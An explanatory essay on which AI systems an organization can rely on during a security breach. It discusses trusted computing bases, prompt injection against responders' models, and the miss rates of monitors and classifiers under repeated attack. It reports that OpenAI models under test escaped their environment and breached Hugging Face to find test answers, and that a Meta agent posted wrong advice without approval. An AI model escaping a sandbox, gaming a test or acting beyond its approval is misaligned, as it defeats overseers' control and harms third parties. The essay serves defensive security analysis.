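# Which AI systems an organization should trust during a security crisis

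## What a breach does to trust, and what a trusted computing base is

Incident response means detecting, analysing, containing and recovering from a security breach. The people who do this, usually called responders or incident handlers, may work for the organization itself, a contractor or a cloud provider. They need to find out quickly how the attacker got in, what the attacker can still reach, what to disconnect and which backups are safe to restore. Many responders now put these questions to AI systems, mainly large language models. These programs are trained on large amounts of text and can read logs and code and write about them in ordinary prose.

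An AI tool runs on a computer, takes data from other computers and acts through someone's account, and during a breach the attacker may control any of these. Computer security has had a concept for this kind of dependence since the 1970s, the trusted computing base (TCB). A system's TCB is every component whose failure or corruption could break the system's security policy, the rules about who may do what with which information.

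### The stages of a response, and where AI comes in

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. It replaces a 2012 edition that described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Most incidents were narrow then, and teams usually finished within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new edition therefore treats response as part of the everyday management of security risk and sorts it under six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Teams feed back lessons from all six at any time instead of waiting until the end.

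To prepare for a breach, an organization writes its policies and procedures, makes and tests backups, and sets up logging on its systems. AI tools help draft the procedures and search the organization's own code for weaknesses.

Detection starts with telemetry, the logs, alerts and other records that systems produce about their own activity. There is far too much for people to read, so Nelson and colleagues recommend software that filters it down to an amount a human can analyse, with regular manual review of whatever automation cannot monitor well. Older products filter with fixed rules and statistics. Language models are now added to these products to group related alerts, summarize them and suggest which are false alarms. Filtering errors are hard to notice because nobody looks at the alerts that were removed.

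Once a team has declared an incident, it has to work out the sequence of events, the machines involved and the root cause. A language model saves the most reading at this stage. It can turn thousands of log lines into a timeline, explain what an unfamiliar script does, or write the database query a responder needs next. Determining how far the incident has spread is often the hardest part. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search may leave the attacker active on machines nobody thought to examine. A tool that wrongly reports a machine as clean can therefore do more damage than a false alarm, which takes up an hour of someone's time.

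Containment means stopping the incident from spreading, for instance by isolating a machine, and eradication means removing what the attacker left behind, such as malware and hijacked accounts. An AI system may recommend these steps or, if it has been given the permissions, carry them out. Automatic containment is older than language models, and Nelson and colleagues suggest that organizations consider it, including by authorizing internet and cloud providers to act for them. They also want human handlers to be able to choose the actions themselves. Some of these choices require judgement. For example, a team that lets an attacker continue for a while so it can watch may learn more but may also lose more systems.

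Recovery means restoring clean backups, rebuilding systems, installing patches and changing passwords. If the attacker is very sophisticated and their methods are not fully known, recovery may include replacing the hardware. AI tools write rebuilding scripts, compare restored settings with the intended ones and draft the final report. The guidance calls for checking every backup for signs of compromise before restoring from it, since a backup made after the intrusion began may contain the intruder's software.

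### What an attacker may control

An organization normally checks facts using its own systems. Logs show who deleted a file, and account names show who sent a request. After a breach, the attacker may control the machines that provide this information.

An intruder with administrator rights on a machine can delete log entries or write false ones, so a log with nothing suspicious in it no longer shows that nothing happened. Nelson and colleagues recommend constantly sending log data to a relatively small number of dedicated servers. This protects older entries from an intruder who controls only the original machine. Entries written after the takeover are still unreliable, because the server stores whatever the compromised machine sends. An intruder who breaks into the log servers can alter the whole organization's records.

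Accounts are no more trustworthy, because a message from the chief administrator's account shows only that the sender has the chief administrator's credentials. If the team discusses the breach in the company's usual chat system, an attacker with a stolen account can read the containment plan before it takes effect, or join the discussion under a colleague's name.

Security tools deserve particular suspicion because many run with high privileges on every machine, so whoever controls their central console can silence alerts everywhere. Nelson and colleagues include the protection mechanisms themselves among the things to monitor for signs of tampering. They also warn that a compromised service provider is dangerous because it has privileged access to its customers' systems, although it can often spot an attack sooner than they can because it sees events across all of them. Their examples of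 incidents include an attacker who obtains administrator credentials at a software provider and one who alters a vendor's product before it goes out to customers.

An AI assistant connected in the usual way depends on all of these. It identifies users by their company accounts, takes its evidence from logs and security tools, and may post its answers in the company chat. A forged log entry can lead it to a false conclusion even if its reasoning is correct. The team also cannot wait until it knows which systems the attacker controls, because it needs working tools to find that out.

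### Bringing one's own tools

Digital forensics is the collection, preservation and analysis of digital evidence so that others can check the conclusions. The field had an answer to part of this problem long before language models. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), or RFC 3227, sets out the internet engineering community's recommended practice. It advises against relying on the suspect machine's own software: "Don't trust the programs on the system."

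An attacker who controls a machine may have replaced the program that lists what is running with a version that leaves out the attacker's own software. A responder who runs that program will see output that looks normal. Brezinski and Killalea therefore tell responders to bring their tools on read-only media, such as a CD, and to prepare a set in advance for each operating system they manage. The tools should also contain all the library code they need, so that they don't use any from the suspect machine. Such tools are known-good because somebody checked them before the incident and stored them out of the attacker's reach.

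The rule has a stated limit. Every program, including one run from a CD, gets its information about the machine from the kernel, the core of the operating system. Some rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence) install themselves in the kernel, and even a clean listing tool will then print a false list.

Other parts of the same guidance are meant to keep responders from damaging the evidence. Responders should collect evidence before analysing it, and analyse a second copy, never the evidence copy. They should start with the data that will disappear soonest, such as the contents of memory, and leave the machine on until they have finished collecting, because shutting it down can destroy evidence. Disconnecting it from the network is also risky, because an attacker may have left a program that wipes the disk when the connection drops. The methods should be reproducible so that independent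 experts can test them, and responders should be ready to testify that their tools are authentic and reliable.

A disk-copying program meets that last demand fairly easily, since a second run on the same disk should give the same result. A language model meets it less easily, because it can word its answer differently on a second run and sometimes reaches a different conclusion. Storing a copy of the model in advance does not prevent this, so the known-good rule applies only partly to AI. The rule helps ensure that the tool is the one the organization stored, but not that its findings are right.

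### From the reference monitor to the trusted computing base

The corrupted kernel raises the more general question of which parts of a system have to be sound before anyone can rely on what it reports or enforces. The classic treatment of this question came out of a problem at the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Guards and locked rooms could keep outsiders away, but they couldn't protect against a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs.

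Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the proposal of a panel of specialists. Its central idea is the reference monitor. The designer lists the subjects of the system (users and the programs acting for them) and its objects (files, devices and other programs), and draws up a table of which subject may do what to which object. A mechanism then checks every attempted access against the table. Anderson set three requirements for it:

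1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. The system invokes it on every access, without exception.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied the requirements to a real system, a Honeywell computer running an operating system called GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, which resembles a reference monitor. But a program had to call on the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not cover every access. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have solved the problem, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Several test teams had also broken in already, so the system was not protected against tampering. A present-day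 language model has billions of parameters, the numbers set during training that determine its output. Its size is one reason specialists dispute whether a model can belong in a trusted computing base at all.

Two other points in the study are relevant to choosing tools in a crisis. First, any program that a designer exempts from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard, so each exception adds to what everybody relies on. Second, a successful attack by a "tiger team", a group that tests a system by attacking it, reveals a flaw, but Anderson argued that a failed attack leaves the system's security unknown, because another team might have succeeded. At the time, no known team had failed. For the same reason, a supplier's clean test result is useful but doesn't show that a system is secure.

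The name "trusted computing base" came later in the decade. Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, written at the research organization MITRE, defined the base as "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system" and described it as an implementation of Anderson's monitor. Nibaldi advised keeping every operation unrelated to security out of the base so that reviewers can concentrate on the rest. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, used the term for the security kernel together with the "trusted processes", the programs allowed to override the kernel's rules.

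The term then entered US government evaluation through the Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria. Many people called it the Orange Book after its cover, as Schaefer recounts in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*; the orange final draft dates from August 1983. The Orange Book widened the idea by applying the term to whatever enforces the policy in a given system, whether a small kernel or the entire machine, and by counting hardware and firmware as well as software. On this usage, every system that enforces a policy has a trusted computing base, even if the system is badly built. These bases differ in size and in how good the evidence for them is.

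Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, applied the concept to networks of machines, where almost every modern breach happens. They define the base as the small amount of hardware and software that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount that "can misbehave without affecting security". Their example is a digitally signed message. The sender computes a signature from the message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If somebody alters the message in storage or in transit, the check fails. The base therefore includes the checking program, the encryption and the keys, but not the storage or the network.

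If an organization signed its log files before the breach and kept the signing key safe, responders can fetch the files from a server the attacker controls and still know whether anyone has changed them. The signature shows only that a file is the same as when the organization signed it, not that its contents were true.

Lampson and colleagues add that a component outside the base can still do harm when it fails, which matters more in a crisis than in normal operation. The corrupted server cannot pass off an altered file as genuine, but it can refuse to deliver the file. They ask only that such a failure never lead the system to grant access it should have denied, though it may deny access it should have granted. Wrongly denied access may be acceptable for a payroll database but disastrous for a hospital waiting for its backups. A team that cannot tolerate the delay has to write availability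 into its policy, which brings more components inside the base.

### Trusted and trustworthy

In computer security, a component is "trusted" if people rely on it, so that its failure would do harm, whether or not they have reason to rely on it. The word is not praise, as it is in ordinary speech. A component is "trustworthy" if good evidence supports the belief that it will behave as required.

Rushby gives the example of the spooler, the program that queues documents for a shared printer. On a military computer the spooler has to read documents of every classification, so it runs at the highest level. It should delete the queued copy of a document after printing it. But the kernel forbids a highly classified program to alter anything at a lower level, because secrets could leak downwards that way, and deletion counts as alteration. The designers' usual solution was to make the spooler a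 trusted process and exempt it from the rule. The secrecy of every document on the machine then depended on the spooler, though the exemption did nothing to make it trustworthy. Rushby quotes a complaint by the security researcher Carl Landwehr that the leading formal model of the day allowed for trusted processes but offered no technique for establishing when a process may be trusted.

An organization that gives an AI assistant permission to read every mailbox or disable any account is trusting it as soon as the permission takes effect, even if nobody has examined it. The organization can narrow the gap between that trust and the evidence for it by gathering more evidence about the assistant or by relying on it for less. Relying on it for less is closer to what Rushby proposed, which was to put a system's functions in separate compartments joined by a few limited channels, so that only a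 few components with narrow tasks need verifying. It is also usually quicker during a breach, because removing a permission takes minutes and evaluating a complex program can take months.

### Four terms for AI systems

When an organization uses AI, what it relies on depends a good deal on how it gets the model and what it connects the model to.

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. The customer sends it a question over a network, perhaps with a few thousand lines of logs, and gets an answer back. The customer needs no special hardware and can use the strongest models on sale. But the customer also depends on the provider's machines and staff and on a working connection, and cannot inspect any of these in depth.

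Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. An organization can store a copy offline before an incident, much as forensic teams stored their CDs. It then has to check for itself that the file is the right one and protect the machine that runs it. Most people get these files from public libraries like Hugging Face, which has suffered a breach.

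An agent is a model connected to tools so it can take a series of actions as well as answer questions. Software runs a command the model has written, returns the result to the model as text, and repeats this until the task is finished or someone stops it. The harm a mistake can do depends largely on the permissions of the account that runs the commands.

Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. This can happen because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. An email that a model is supposed to summarize may contain a sentence telling it to do something else, and sometimes the model follows it. Incident responders are unusually exposed to this because the attacker wrote much of what they need to read, including phishing emails, malicious scripts and file names in the logs.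 An injected instruction can corrupt a summary even if the model only answers questions, and it can delete evidence if the model is an agent with administrator permissions.

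## Whether an AI model belongs in the trusted computing base

An organization that brings a language model into its security work has to decide how much may depend on it. One answer from computer security is that nothing should. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anything that security depends on should be small, resistant to tampering and open to verification.
2. A large language model is none of these.
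3. So security should not depend on a large language model.

The first premise applies Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor to the whole base, which makes it a standard for what people ought to rely on. In the Orange Book's sense, however, the TCB consists of the components they do rely on, good or bad. The argument therefore can't show that a particular model is outside an organization's TCB. At most, it shows that the organization should have kept the model out. Authors often use "TCB" without saying which sense they mean, and separating the two resolves some of their disagreement.

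### How far a language model falls short

Size is the weakest part of the second premise, because excluding components for size alone would leave very little software to run. Nobody can completely analyse a modern operating system either, since today's are many times larger than the one Anderson found too big to analyse. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for controlling agents, still counts the host operating system and the Python interpreter in its own TCB.

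Tampering is a more serious problem. An organization can protect a model's weights as it protects any other file, but prompt injection may let an attacker who can't touch the file change what the model does. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, argues that the common practice of giving a model a list of prohibitions and relying on it to obey them makes the model its own reference monitor. An instruction meets none of Anderson's requirements for one. Later text can override it, for example, and the model sometimes fails to take it into account. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, reaches the same conclusion and adds that careful wording cannot protect a rule in the prompt.

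In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) state a theorem about models that receive trusted instructions and untrusted content as one stream of text. If a model has only the text itself to tell the two apart, an attacker could write some text that the model will, with non-zero probability, treat as a trusted instruction. They only sketch the proof, which is that an attacker can reproduce whatever features mark a genuine instruction. Databases avoid this problem because a program can send the command and the user's data through separate channels. The theorem rules out a guarantee that such attacks will always fail, but it doesn't establish how often they work in practice, and it would hold even for a model that was fooled once in a billion attempts.

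*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares a model with the no-execute bit, a processor feature that stops the machine from running data as if it were a program. The bit works every time, so engineers can build other protections on it. Training a model never to do something gives weaker assurance, which holds with a probability that depends on the input and the context. According to the paper, nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy correctly.

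In its experiments, *CAGE* (2026) used a language model to judge whether an action was safe. Across three harmless rewordings of the same instruction, the model's verdict ranged over the whole scale from 0 to 1. The model had 32 billion parameters, dated from 2024, and was much weaker than the best current ones, so the size of the swing may not carry over to them. It is still difficult to prove that no harmless rewording would change a stronger model's verdict in this way.

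An operating system has bugs, but its makers can specify what each system call should do and correct the code when it does something else. No comparable specification exists for what a model should do with every possible text. This matters most during a breach, when the attacker writes some of the text the model reads.

### Where published designs put the model

People who describe existing systems tend to say that the model is part of the trusted computing base (TCB). Christodorescu and colleagues write that in many agentic systems the model has become a central part of the TCB, although it is probabilistic and opaque. They think building provable defences on such a base is "a challenging—perhaps impossible—task". They would rather correct the model with outside facts. Their example, SkillFence, checks a voice assistant's interpretation of a command against the user's browsing history and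 installed apps.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) also include the model in the TCB in their survey, *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*. They list its weights and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), along with the sandboxes that run tools, the credential store and the organization's indexed documents. In the same passage, they call the model an "untrusted code generator" and say operators should assume that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The two statements are compatible if "trusted" does not mean "trustworthy". The system relies on the weights, since someone who replaced them would control everything the model writes, but this doesn't give anyone good reason to rely on what the genuine model writes.

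People who design new systems mostly put the model outside. Bhattarai and Vu's base consists of ordinary code:

- a parser for the actions the model proposes
- a policy engine
- a component that labels data and checks where it flows
- adapters that turn approved actions into tool calls
- a log that nobody can rewrite

Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, set nearly the same boundary and also exclude summarizers, retrieval models and heuristic classifiers. *Kairos* (2026) limits the trusted computing base to an isolation layer, a monitor and the host machine, and assumes that the agent may be entirely hostile. In all these designs, the model proposes an action and something else decides whether it happens. The section on containment and recovery examines this arrangement.

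Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) take an intermediate position in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*. Their system, Omega, treats a model as untrusted until the platform has measured it, which means computing a digest of the model file and including it in an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what is running. After that, they assume that the model behaves according to its measurement. But the digest only identifies the file and doesn't change when the model follows an injected instruction, so measurement can detect a swapped model but not a prompt injection. Omega also checks every external action against a policy, so it doesn't depend on measurement alone.

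Keeping a model outside the trusted computing base is harder than it looks in the diagrams, because many rules depend on what the data means. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentKernel* that an operating system detects no problem when an agent writes a file through the proper call, even if the contents come from a memory entry that an attacker has poisoned. Enforcing a rule such as "send no confidential material outside the company" requires some way to determine what is confidential. Sharma and Shah concede that this may be a probabilistic classifier, with their deterministic code enforcing the rule based on its answer. They also warn that an attacker can combine several permitted actions into a harmful sequence, and detecting it may also require a probabilistic tool.

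*Trident* (2026) similarly depends on a language model, but at an earlier step. A language model writes the policy that its monitor enforces, though the monitor itself is not a language model. If the policy permits too much, so will the monitor. *Trident* reduces this risk by keeping untrusted data away from the model that writes the policy, but the model can still make ordinary mistakes.

Turning a model's uncertain judgement into a yes or no can also lose information, as *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) explains. Suppose a monitor ignores any warning with a probability below 50%, and a classifier gives each of two messages a 40% chance of containing a secret. The monitor ignores both warnings, even though the probability that at least one message contains a secret is 64% if the two chances are independent. The paper proposes keeping the probabilities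 throughout the calculation and applying the threshold once, to the total risk. The monitor then adds no error of its own, but it still inherits the classifier's errors.

### What a check that stops 99% of attempts is worth

Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time, and note that an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chance of success. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This probability passes 50% at the 69th attempt and reaches 63% at 100 attempts and 95% at 300.

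| Share of attempts the check stops | At least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 300 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 75% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 26% |

To keep the attacker's chance below 1% over 300 tries, the check could miss only about one attempt in 30,000.

The 87% in the table was measured on a pipeline Shkolnikov built, which strips instructions out of untrusted text and labels the rest by source before a model sees it. With an unmodified open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B, the pipeline raised the share of attacks defended against from 27% to 94%. The share fell to 87% when the attacks adapted to the defence. Shkolnikov treats this result separately from a second layer, a fixed monitor that decides which operation runs and whether any outside action follows. The monitor uses only the trusted inputs, and Shkolnikov proved that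 no untrusted text can change its decision.

Real attempts are rarely independent, which can help either the defender or the attacker. If the check always gives the same answer to the same text, repeating a failed attempt gains nothing. If every text an attacker can think of fails for the same reason, the chance of success may stay close to 1% however many times the attacker tries. But an attacker learns from failures and changes the text. Christodorescu and colleagues note that search and optimization methods can find harmful inputs that look harmless much more efficiently than random attempts. Once an attacker has found a text that works, it may work every time. The independent case is a reasonable middle estimate for an attacker who varies the attempts without learning much from them.

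A defender can limit how many tries an attacker gets. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding agent in which a model-based classifier, instead of the user, approves or blocks each risky command. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. If a check stops 99% of attempts, an attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty tries, and a 3% chance in three. These limits are useful, but they apply only to attempts against the defender's own copy. Anyone can buy access to a hosted model or download an open-weight one, and practice attacks on it until one works.

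A system can also pass every test and still be vulnerable. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its latest models with auto mode on. If each independent attempt had a 0.4% chance of success, all 720 would still fail about one time in twenty, and 300 new attempts would have around a 70% chance of at least one success. The evaluation ran 72 scenarios ten times each, so it contained fewer than 720 independent trials, and the testers had tuned the attacks to an older model. The result is good evidence that these particular attacks don't work, but another attacker might still succeed, as with Anderson's tiger teams.

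### People make mistakes too

If the argument at the start of this section excludes models, it also excludes people, who are the usual alternative and don't meet Anderson's standard either. Nobody can completely verify an analyst's judgement, and phishing works because text can change what people do. *Agent libOS* counts the human operator as part of its TCB whenever the system accepts that person's approval.

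Anthropic tested how well people review permission requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused these commands 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

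The two checks together did hardly better than the classifier alone, because the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Having a human approve every step is therefore very little evidence that a system is secure, unless the human can notice problems.

The figures may not apply directly to a security team. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake. An analyst who knows that an intruder is on the network has reason to read more carefully. Attention also seems to depend on the kind of decision. In Anthropic's data, users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A responder who reviews one containment plan may well catch more problems than one who approves eighty separate commands.

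The study shows that a model's unreliability is not enough reason to give the decision to a person, since ordinary code is more reliable than either. But code can enforce only the rules that someone has written down exactly. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that writing such rules is hard, since deciding in general whether an arbitrary action is safe is related to problems that no program can solve. They reply that their design enforces the rules people specify, and that a conservative rule will sometimes block a legitimate action. When no exact rule covers a question, a person or a model has to decide, and either can be wrong.

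Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* argues that a classifier can be valuable even if it makes mistakes. An earlier version of the auto mode classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that the agent had really attempted, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A 17% miss rate is a great improvement over having no checks, but arguably a step backwards from carefully reviewing every action.

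Bhattarai and Vu take the opposite view of such numbers and write that "probabilistic compliance is not compliance". An attack that works 5% of the time is still a serious threat if a single success exposes the organization's passwords. Both positions are reasonable, but they apply to different cases. The average miss rate is a fair guide to the harm that remains from an overeager coding agent, because the agent isn't searching for the classifier's weak points. An intruder is searching for them, so the chance of at least one success matters more. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, tested the newer classifier with attacks designed to defeat it, and the classifier still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. At that rate, an intruder who makes ten independent attempts has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Both of Anthropic's articles still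 recommend careful human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure, and a breach response consists largely of such changes.

### Advice that people act on

The strongest objection to designs that keep the model outside the trusted computing base applies even when those designs work. If ordinary code checks everything the model tries to do, and no injected text can make it take a forbidden action, people will still read what the model writes and act on it. If they do so without checking, they depend on the model as much as if it had acted itself.

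In March 2026, an AI agent's advice led to a security incident at Meta. Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* first reported the incident, and The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) gives a fuller account. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum. An engineer asked an internal AI agent to analyse it, and the agent posted its answer on the forum without approval. The answer was wrong. An employee followed it, and for almost two hours Meta staff could see company and user data they were not authorized to see. Meta classed the incident as SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

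Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question" and that the employee knew it was a bot. The spokesperson also said that further checks by the person who acted would have prevented the incident, and that nobody had mishandled user data. This defence of the agent also shows how little limiting its actions would have achieved. A monitor could have blocked the forum post but not the change that exposed the data, because a person with the authority to make that change made it. Meta's access rules therefore depended on the judgement of an employee who was relying on the agent.

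Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that their design prevents forbidden actions but not unsafe suggestions, and they distinguish "authorization security" from safety in general. For many uses, authorization security covers most of the risk. It covers less during a breach, because responders have the authority to do a lot of damage. They can wipe a machine that holds the only evidence, restore an infected backup, or close the alert that would have led them to the intruder. No access rule forbids these actions, and each can follow from one wrong sentence in a summary.

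### Enforcing a rule and informing a decision

Both action and advice can put a model inside the TCB, so it is better to classify a model's role by what happens when the model is wrong. A model *enforces* a rule if its wrong answer is enough by itself to break the rule. It *informs* a decision if a person or another system decides, has other evidence, and could catch the wrong answer before it does serious harm.

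*Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026), a study of programs that delegate some decisions to AI models, recommends a similar separation. Developers can let a model guide the decisions that benefit from its judgement, while separate checks enforce the guarantees that must hold whatever the model outputs. Operations should go through those checks even when the model's confidence is high. The study also proposes testing a program by deliberately feeding it wrong judgements. A security team can do the same in an exercise or on paper, by assuming the worst answer the model could give and tracing what would happen next.

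The same model can be inside the trusted computing base for one task and outside it for another. Suppose a team has 400 machines to examine and asks a model which to examine first. If the model puts the infected machine last, the team loses hours but still reaches it, so the model has only informed the team's decision. If the team instead asks which machines are clean and examines only the others, a wrong answer can leave the intruder in place. The team is then relying on the model to enforce the rule that no compromised machine goes back into service. The model, its permissions and perhaps even its output are the same in both cases, but in the second nobody examines the machines it cleared.

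Human approval alone doesn't change a model's role from enforcing to informing. The testers had formal authority over every command, yet they approved 86% of the dangerous ones. If a responder approves a restoration after reading only the model's statement that the backup is clean, the decision is still effectively the model's. Comparing the backup's digest with a record from before the intrusion gives the responder evidence that didn't come from the model. Shkolnikov's rule for sources can help show which claims depend on the model. Under this rule, a less trusted source may contribute to an answer but may not overrule a more trusted one, and a claim that rests on it alone should name it. For example, writing "the model found no sign of entry before 3 May" in an incident log, instead of "no entry before 3 May", lets the next shift see what still needs checking.

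Whether a model belongs in the TCB therefore depends on the decision. If a rule can be stated exactly, such as "no agent may delete archived logs", ordinary code should enforce it rather than a model. Code cannot settle whether a script is malicious or whether an intruder has left, but a model can help people judge these questions when they have other evidence and time to examine it. In a crisis they may have neither. The model is then part of the TCB for that decision, even if the system diagram places it outside, and the team needs to know which model it is using, who could have altered it and how often it is wrong.

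## Using a provider's model or running one in-house

During a breach in July 2026, the security team at Hugging Face, the public model library, first sent the evidence to hosted models, whose guardrails blocked the work. The team then switched to an open-weight model on its own infrastructure, which solved the problem of refusals. Several security writers now cite the case as a reason to keep a model in-house. But during a breach, the attacker may have reached the machines that run an in-house model, which is a harder problem than refusals.

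### How Hugging Face investigated the breach

The intruder got in through the system that processes users' datasets, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters (groups of machines that work as one system) over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion when its AI system, which uses a language model to sort security telemetry, connected several separate signals. Each early probe was too weak to trigger an alarm by itself, Rob T. Lee wrote for the training institute SANS. Lee co-authored the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a review for security executives.

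The system connected the signals but failed to alert the on-call team, according to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

The team then had to work out what the intruder had done, and first tried frontier models, the most capable on sale, through their providers' commercial interfaces. The requests contained real attack commands, malicious code and traces of the channel the intruder used to control the hijacked machines. The providers' guardrails blocked them because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company did not name the models, SC Media noted, so outsiders can't check whether another provider would have accepted the same requests.

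The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released about a month earlier. Agents built on it went through a log of more than 17,000 events. They reconstructed the timeline, listed signs of compromise, identified the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days, but it didn't time a second team doing the same work by hand.

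Hugging Face followed with a technical timeline on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. It covers about 17,600 actions over five days, 7,677 of them on 11 July. According to the company's summary, which appears in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the intruder had split up and encrypted some of its code, and the team also used open-weight models, mainly GLM 5.2, to decipher most of it.

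During the response, Hugging Face didn't know who the intruder was. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own models were probably responsible. It had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards switched off, and they had escaped from the test environment to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident supports some of Hugging Face's findings. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced, in an online storage account that the models had used. Hugging Face's investigators had also found that account, along with the name of an OpenAI server. The two investigations, one starting from the victim's systems and the other from OpenAI's, agreed on several facts, but OpenAI does not say which of these Hugging Face had found with GLM 5.2.

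The team used GLM 5.2 to inform its response but did not rely on it to decide which machines were safe. Responders couldn't tell pieces of test code scattered across the systems from real rootkits, so, according to Lee, the team rebuilt about a third of the infrastructure from clean images. If the model had wrongly called one of those machines clean, the error would have done little harm because the team was replacing the machine anyway.

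### What each choice adds to the trusted computing base

Both choices leave the organization relying on its logs and on the people who read the answers. They differ in what they add.

| | Hosted model | In-house model |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The provider's, which the customer cannot inspect | The organization's own, which the attacker may have reached |
| Software around the model | The provider's, plus that of any reseller | Serving software that the organization must configure and patch |
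| Access | An internet connection and an account with the provider | A local network and local accounts |
| People | The provider's staff | The organization's own staff, who must know how to run the model |
| Limits on use | The provider's filters and terms, which can change | Whatever the model itself refuses |
| Evidence | Leaves the organization, and the provider may keep a copy | Stays inside, if the machine is secure |

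The last row mattered to Hugging Face, whose log mentioned working credentials. The company counted keeping these credentials and all of the attacker's data inside its environment as a second benefit of GLM 5.2. An organization that uses a hosted model can reduce the risk of exposing working credentials by replacing them before it sends the log. But unless it replaces all of its credentials, it may need the log to find out which ones the intruder took. The Cloud Security Alliance lists mass replacement of credentials among the steps that worked in Hugging Face's response.

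With a hosted model, account security deserves as much attention as the provider. Someone who steals a responder's login may be able to read earlier questions and answers, and so learn what the team knows. Buying through a reseller adds another company with its own rules. For example, the code editor Cursor offers Anthropic's models, but its *Cyber Safeguards* states that Cursor cannot honour its usual privacy setting for requests to models with reduced cyber safeguards.

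An organization needs more hardware of its own to run a model in-house. GLM 5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). At two bytes each, the weights alone take up about 1,500 gigabytes of memory. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to about 380 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality, but that is still far more than an ordinary workstation has. One reader commented under Hugging Face's disclosure that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers are enough for forensic work with GLM 5.2. Another asked whether a model with 27 billion parameters would be enough for organizations that can't afford such hardware. Hugging Face used the large model, so the case doesn't show whether a smaller one would work.

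Running a model in-house requires serving software, which loads the model's weights and passes questions to it. Careless installation of this software can undo the benefit of keeping data in-house. Security Arsenal, a security firm, warns that the popular serving program Ollama does not require a password by default. Under some settings, anyone on the same network may be able to query the model or load a different one. If the program also handles evidence from the incident, the evidence may leak too.

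Hugging Face's staff was also unusual in working with open-weight models every day, so it could change models in the middle of an incident. A hospital or a city government would probably need to install the model, write the analysis tools and practise with them beforehand. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, forensics instructor Mari DeGrazia says local models would keep their data private, lower costs on large volumes of evidence, and free them from providers' content restrictions and rate limits. DeGrazia teaches a course on local models but advises against using only those, since frontier models are usually the best available and many workflows can switch between the two.

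Using GLM 5.2 also means trusting its maker. A later section covers the separate problem of whether an authentic model could contain hidden behaviour.

### Whether the in-house machine is outside the breach

A model run in-house may still be on a machine the attacker can reach. Even with a better model, an intruder who controls that machine could remove lines from a log before the model reads them, change the model's answers before they appear on screen, or read the answers to anticipate the team's next steps.

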